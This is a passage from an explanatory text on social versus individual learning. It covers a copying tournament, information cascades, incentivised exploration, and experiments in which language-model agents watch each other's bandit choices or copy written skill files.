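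Observing others was advantageous even though 53% of Observe moves in the pairwise stage added no new arm, mostly because the observer already knew the one it saw. A version of discountmachine that could only innovate came last when it replaced the original among the finalists. When the two versions competed directly, the innovating one established itself only once each payoff's chance of changing reached 50% per round.

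A winning strategy is not necessarily good for a population in which everyone uses it. When the organisers ran each finalist on its own, the strategies that had ranked highest tended to produce the lowest average payoffs. Strategies that only copied still needed a source of new arms. In the tournament, copying errors supplied some, because an observer sometimes learned a random arm instead of the one it had watched. Without these errors, populations of pure copiers could not keep their payoffs high. Discountmachine still won without copying errors when other strategies were present to innovate. The results are therefore consistent with Rogers' warning about the group, but not with his prediction of a stable mixture of copiers and individual learners, because the winner almost completely dominated the version of itself that innovated.

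The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that the tournament contributed to a premature conclusion that learning from others is generally better than learning alone. Its rules do give individual learning little chance to do well. Innovate always picks an unknown arm at random, so an agent cannot use what it has learned to pick a more promising one.

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tournament that added a Refine move, which raised the payoff of an arm the agent already knew. Agents that copied a refined arm acquired the improved version. Among the 51 entries, strategies that spent more time refining tended to score lower. Simple copying did best once the level of refinement was already high, and populations settled on a few arms. Free riding can thus reduce the effort agents put into improving discoveries as well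 as making them.

### Information cascades

Observers in the tournament saw payoffs, with some error. Copying can go wrong much faster if observers see only choices, even when every observer reasons correctly.

Suppose people choose one at a time between a better restaurant and a worse one. Each person has a private hint that points to the better one 60% of the time. Each also sees which restaurant the earlier people chose, but not their hints or how much they enjoyed the meal. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced picks at random.

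1. The first person follows their own hint and is right with probability 0.6.
2. If the second person's hint agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, they pick at random.
3. Both are right with probability $0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.48$. Both are wrong with probability $0.4 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 0.28$. They split in the remaining 24% of cases.
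4. If they made the same choice, the third person should join them whatever their own hint is. Two matching choices are right 63% of the time (0.48 out of 0.76), so they outweigh a hint that is right 60% of the time.
5. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their hint. The fourth person has the same evidence from earlier choices as the third did, so they also join in, as does everyone after them.
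6. If the first two people split, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

Economists call this an information cascade. The group settles on the wrong restaurant with probability 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so a line of a thousand people does hardly better than one person with a hint. If people could see one another's hints, following the majority of 100 hints would be right about 98% of the time. People in the line still get hints, but their choices stop revealing them, usually after the first two people.

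A long line outside the restaurant makes the choice look well supported, but it provides no more evidence than the first two matching choices. A cascade is therefore fragile. Someone with a hint that is right more than 63% of the time would follow the hint rather than the crowd, and others who knew how good that hint was could then reconsider.

The group would do better if some people chose without looking at others' choices. If the first 21 people did this, the option most of them chose would be right about 83% of the time. Each of them would give up at most three percentage points of accuracy, and the people who came later would get most of the benefit. This is the same conflict the two agents with levers faced, except that here an agent contributes by acting on its own evidence instead of by trying something new.

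### When past rewards are public

Showing everyone the past rewards would prevent this kind of cascade, but it would not make anyone explore. In the earlier example, a learner tried a risky and a safe option once each and then always chose the one with the higher average. It abandoned the risky option, which was better, about 62% of the time.

Now suppose that customers arrive one at a time, each choosing once. The first two try one option each, and everyone after them sees all earlier rewards and picks the option with the higher average. Their shared record grows as the single learner's did, so they abandon the risky option with the same probability. Even a million customers would not lower this probability, because once they all avoid an option, no new rewards from it are recorded.

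If ten people kept separate records, each would have a 62% chance of abandoning the risky option, but there would be only a 0.8% chance that all ten abandoned it. In the other 99.2% of cases, at least one person would still be using it and could show the rest a long record of good results. Learning separately first and sharing later can therefore be better than sharing from the start.

Each customer behaves sensibly, since a person who chooses only once gains nothing from information that arrives afterwards. Research on incentivised exploration studies how to make exploring worthwhile for such people. One approach is for a website to collect all the results and show customers a recommendation instead of the results themselves.

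Suppose N customers each make one pull in the lever example without a trap. If the website recommended nothing, none would try the new lever. Instead, it recommends the new lever to the first customer, and to everyone else only if the lever gave the first customer a reward of 1. Customers know this rule but not their place in line.

1. A customer gets a recommendation for the new lever either because they are the tester, with probability 1/N, or because they are not and the lever is good, with probability $0.1(N - 1)/N$.
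2. The lever is good and the customer gets the recommendation with probability 0.1, since everyone gets it if the lever is good.
3. Dividing the second probability by the total of the first two gives an expected reward from following the recommendation of

$$\frac{0.1N}{0.9 + 0.1N}$$

This exceeds the known lever's 0.5 when N is greater than 9, the same threshold as for a single agent with T pulls. With 100 customers, it is about 0.92. The group's expected total rises from 50 to 54.55, the same as if one agent had made all 100 pulls.

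The method works only if the tester does not know they are first. The website could instead pay a willing tester 0.4 to cover the average loss, which is much less than the 4.95 that the other 99 customers gain on average. Payment is also fairer if the lever might be a trap, because a recommendation would hide the danger from the one person who faces it.

### Ten language models and 25 levers

AI agents can already download instructions that other agents use, so the same conflict could arise among them. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested whether language models that each pursue their own reward learn more when they can watch one another.

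In Jha and colleagues' main bandit experiment, ten agents chose among 25 arms over 100 rounds. Each arm had a fixed average payoff, but individual rewards were noisy. In each round, an agent could look at one other agent's last arm and payoff before pulling an arm itself. It had 4,096 tokens for both decisions, and if it ran out before pulling an arm, it earned nothing that round. They ran each model in eight versions of the environment, with and without letting agents watch others.

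They first tested a hand-designed learner with no language model, to check that watching others could help at all. It applies the upper confidence bound rule twice, first to decide whether to consult another agent and which one, and then to choose an arm. Over 100 rounds, it earned 25.68 more per agent than the ordinary rule without social information, with a standard error of 2.87. Most of the gain came from finding good arms sooner. The advantage shrank when payoffs changed every ten rounds.

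The language models did not get this benefit. The table shows how the results changed when agents could watch one another.

| Model | Reward per token | Total reward | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −29.6% | +1.5% | Neither |
| Ministral-3-14B | −41.8% | +4.0% | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −51.9% | −20.7% | Reward per token only |

Jha and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons they made. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much as before but used more tokens. With only eight environments, the experiment could reliably detect only drops larger than about 43% in Qwen's reward per token, so the smaller drop in the table may still be real. Among groups that had used the same number of tokens, none of the three models showed a significant gain or loss in reward.

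GPT-OSS did badly even though, in 93.2% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the copied arm was better than any the agent had found for itself. When its agents could watch one another, groups quickly settled on far fewer arms than groups of solo agents did. Qwen's groups also used fewer arms for much of the experiment. Copying helped the individual agent but reduced the number of arms the group tested.

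Qwen agents also sometimes used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to watch that they had none left to pull an arm. They completed a pull in 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% when they worked alone.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, giving solo and social groups the same treatment:

- They reserved half of the tokens for pulling an arm. Qwen's social agents then completed about 20 percentage points more of their pulls.
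- They blocked watching in a random 15% of cases and made the agent pull an arm that it had neither tried nor seen, if one remained. This increased the variety of arms that GPT-OSS's social agents pulled.

Neither change made social groups reliably better than solo groups. Forced exploration raised Ministral's reward by 1.03 per round when agents worked alone but by only 0.33 when they could watch others, partly because the social agents then left more of their pulls incomplete. Having more arms to choose from does not help an agent if it cannot weigh what it saw others do against its own results, or if it runs out of tokens before it finishes comparing them.

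Narrow search does not always reduce reward in the short run. In another version, with effectively unlimited arms, watching others reduced independent discovery for all three models. GPT-OSS still earned an estimated 0.82 more per round when payoffs stayed fixed, though the standard error was 0.47. The estimated advantage fell to 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and disappeared when they changed every ten. Rogers' model predicts this pattern, because copied information goes out of date faster in a changing environment.

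### Sharing written skills

An agent can use another agent's written instructions as a starting point and improve them, which it cannot do with the arms of a bandit. In a further experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents revise skill files, which are written procedures that a model reads before doing a task. The agents worked on IFBench, a benchmark in which a program checks whether each answer follows several instructions.

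After an initial round, groups of five agents worked for 49 more. In each of these, an agent could revise a skill, test one on 100 training examples, leave its collection unchanged or, in social groups, copy a skill from another agent. The researchers then measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They ran six groups per condition with each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

At equal token cost, social groups of GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo groups, and those of GLM scored 0.98 points higher. Neither difference was significant. The two models used copying differently, though:

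| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which social agents copied | 36% | 8% |
| Main effect of being able to copy | About a third fewer learning tokens | Accuracy 1.3 points higher on average during learning, but similar to solo groups at the end |
| Separate origins of the final five skills, solo groups | 4.8 | 5 |
| Separate origins of the final five skills, social groups | 1 | 2.3 |

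Some of the token savings come from the experiment's design, because an agent that copied a skill did not have to test it on the 100 training examples. The last two rows count how many different first revisions the group's final skills came from. Agents built on one another's work. In GPT-OSS's social groups, 83% of the final skills had been revised, copied by another agent and then revised again, as had 57% in GLM's. But in GPT-OSS's social groups, all five agents' final skills typically came from the same first revision.

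The timing of copying also matters. GLM's agents had mostly copied early, so Jha and colleagues tested whether early copying explained the agents' faster progress. They made every agent copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or spread over the whole experiment. With GLM, the groups that spread their copying out finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 points above solo groups. With GPT-OSS, the difference was in the same direction but smaller and not significant. Early copying probably helped less because the other agents had often not changed anything yet. About 21% of the skills that GLM's agents copied early were still the original file everyone started with, compared with 4% when they spread their copying out.
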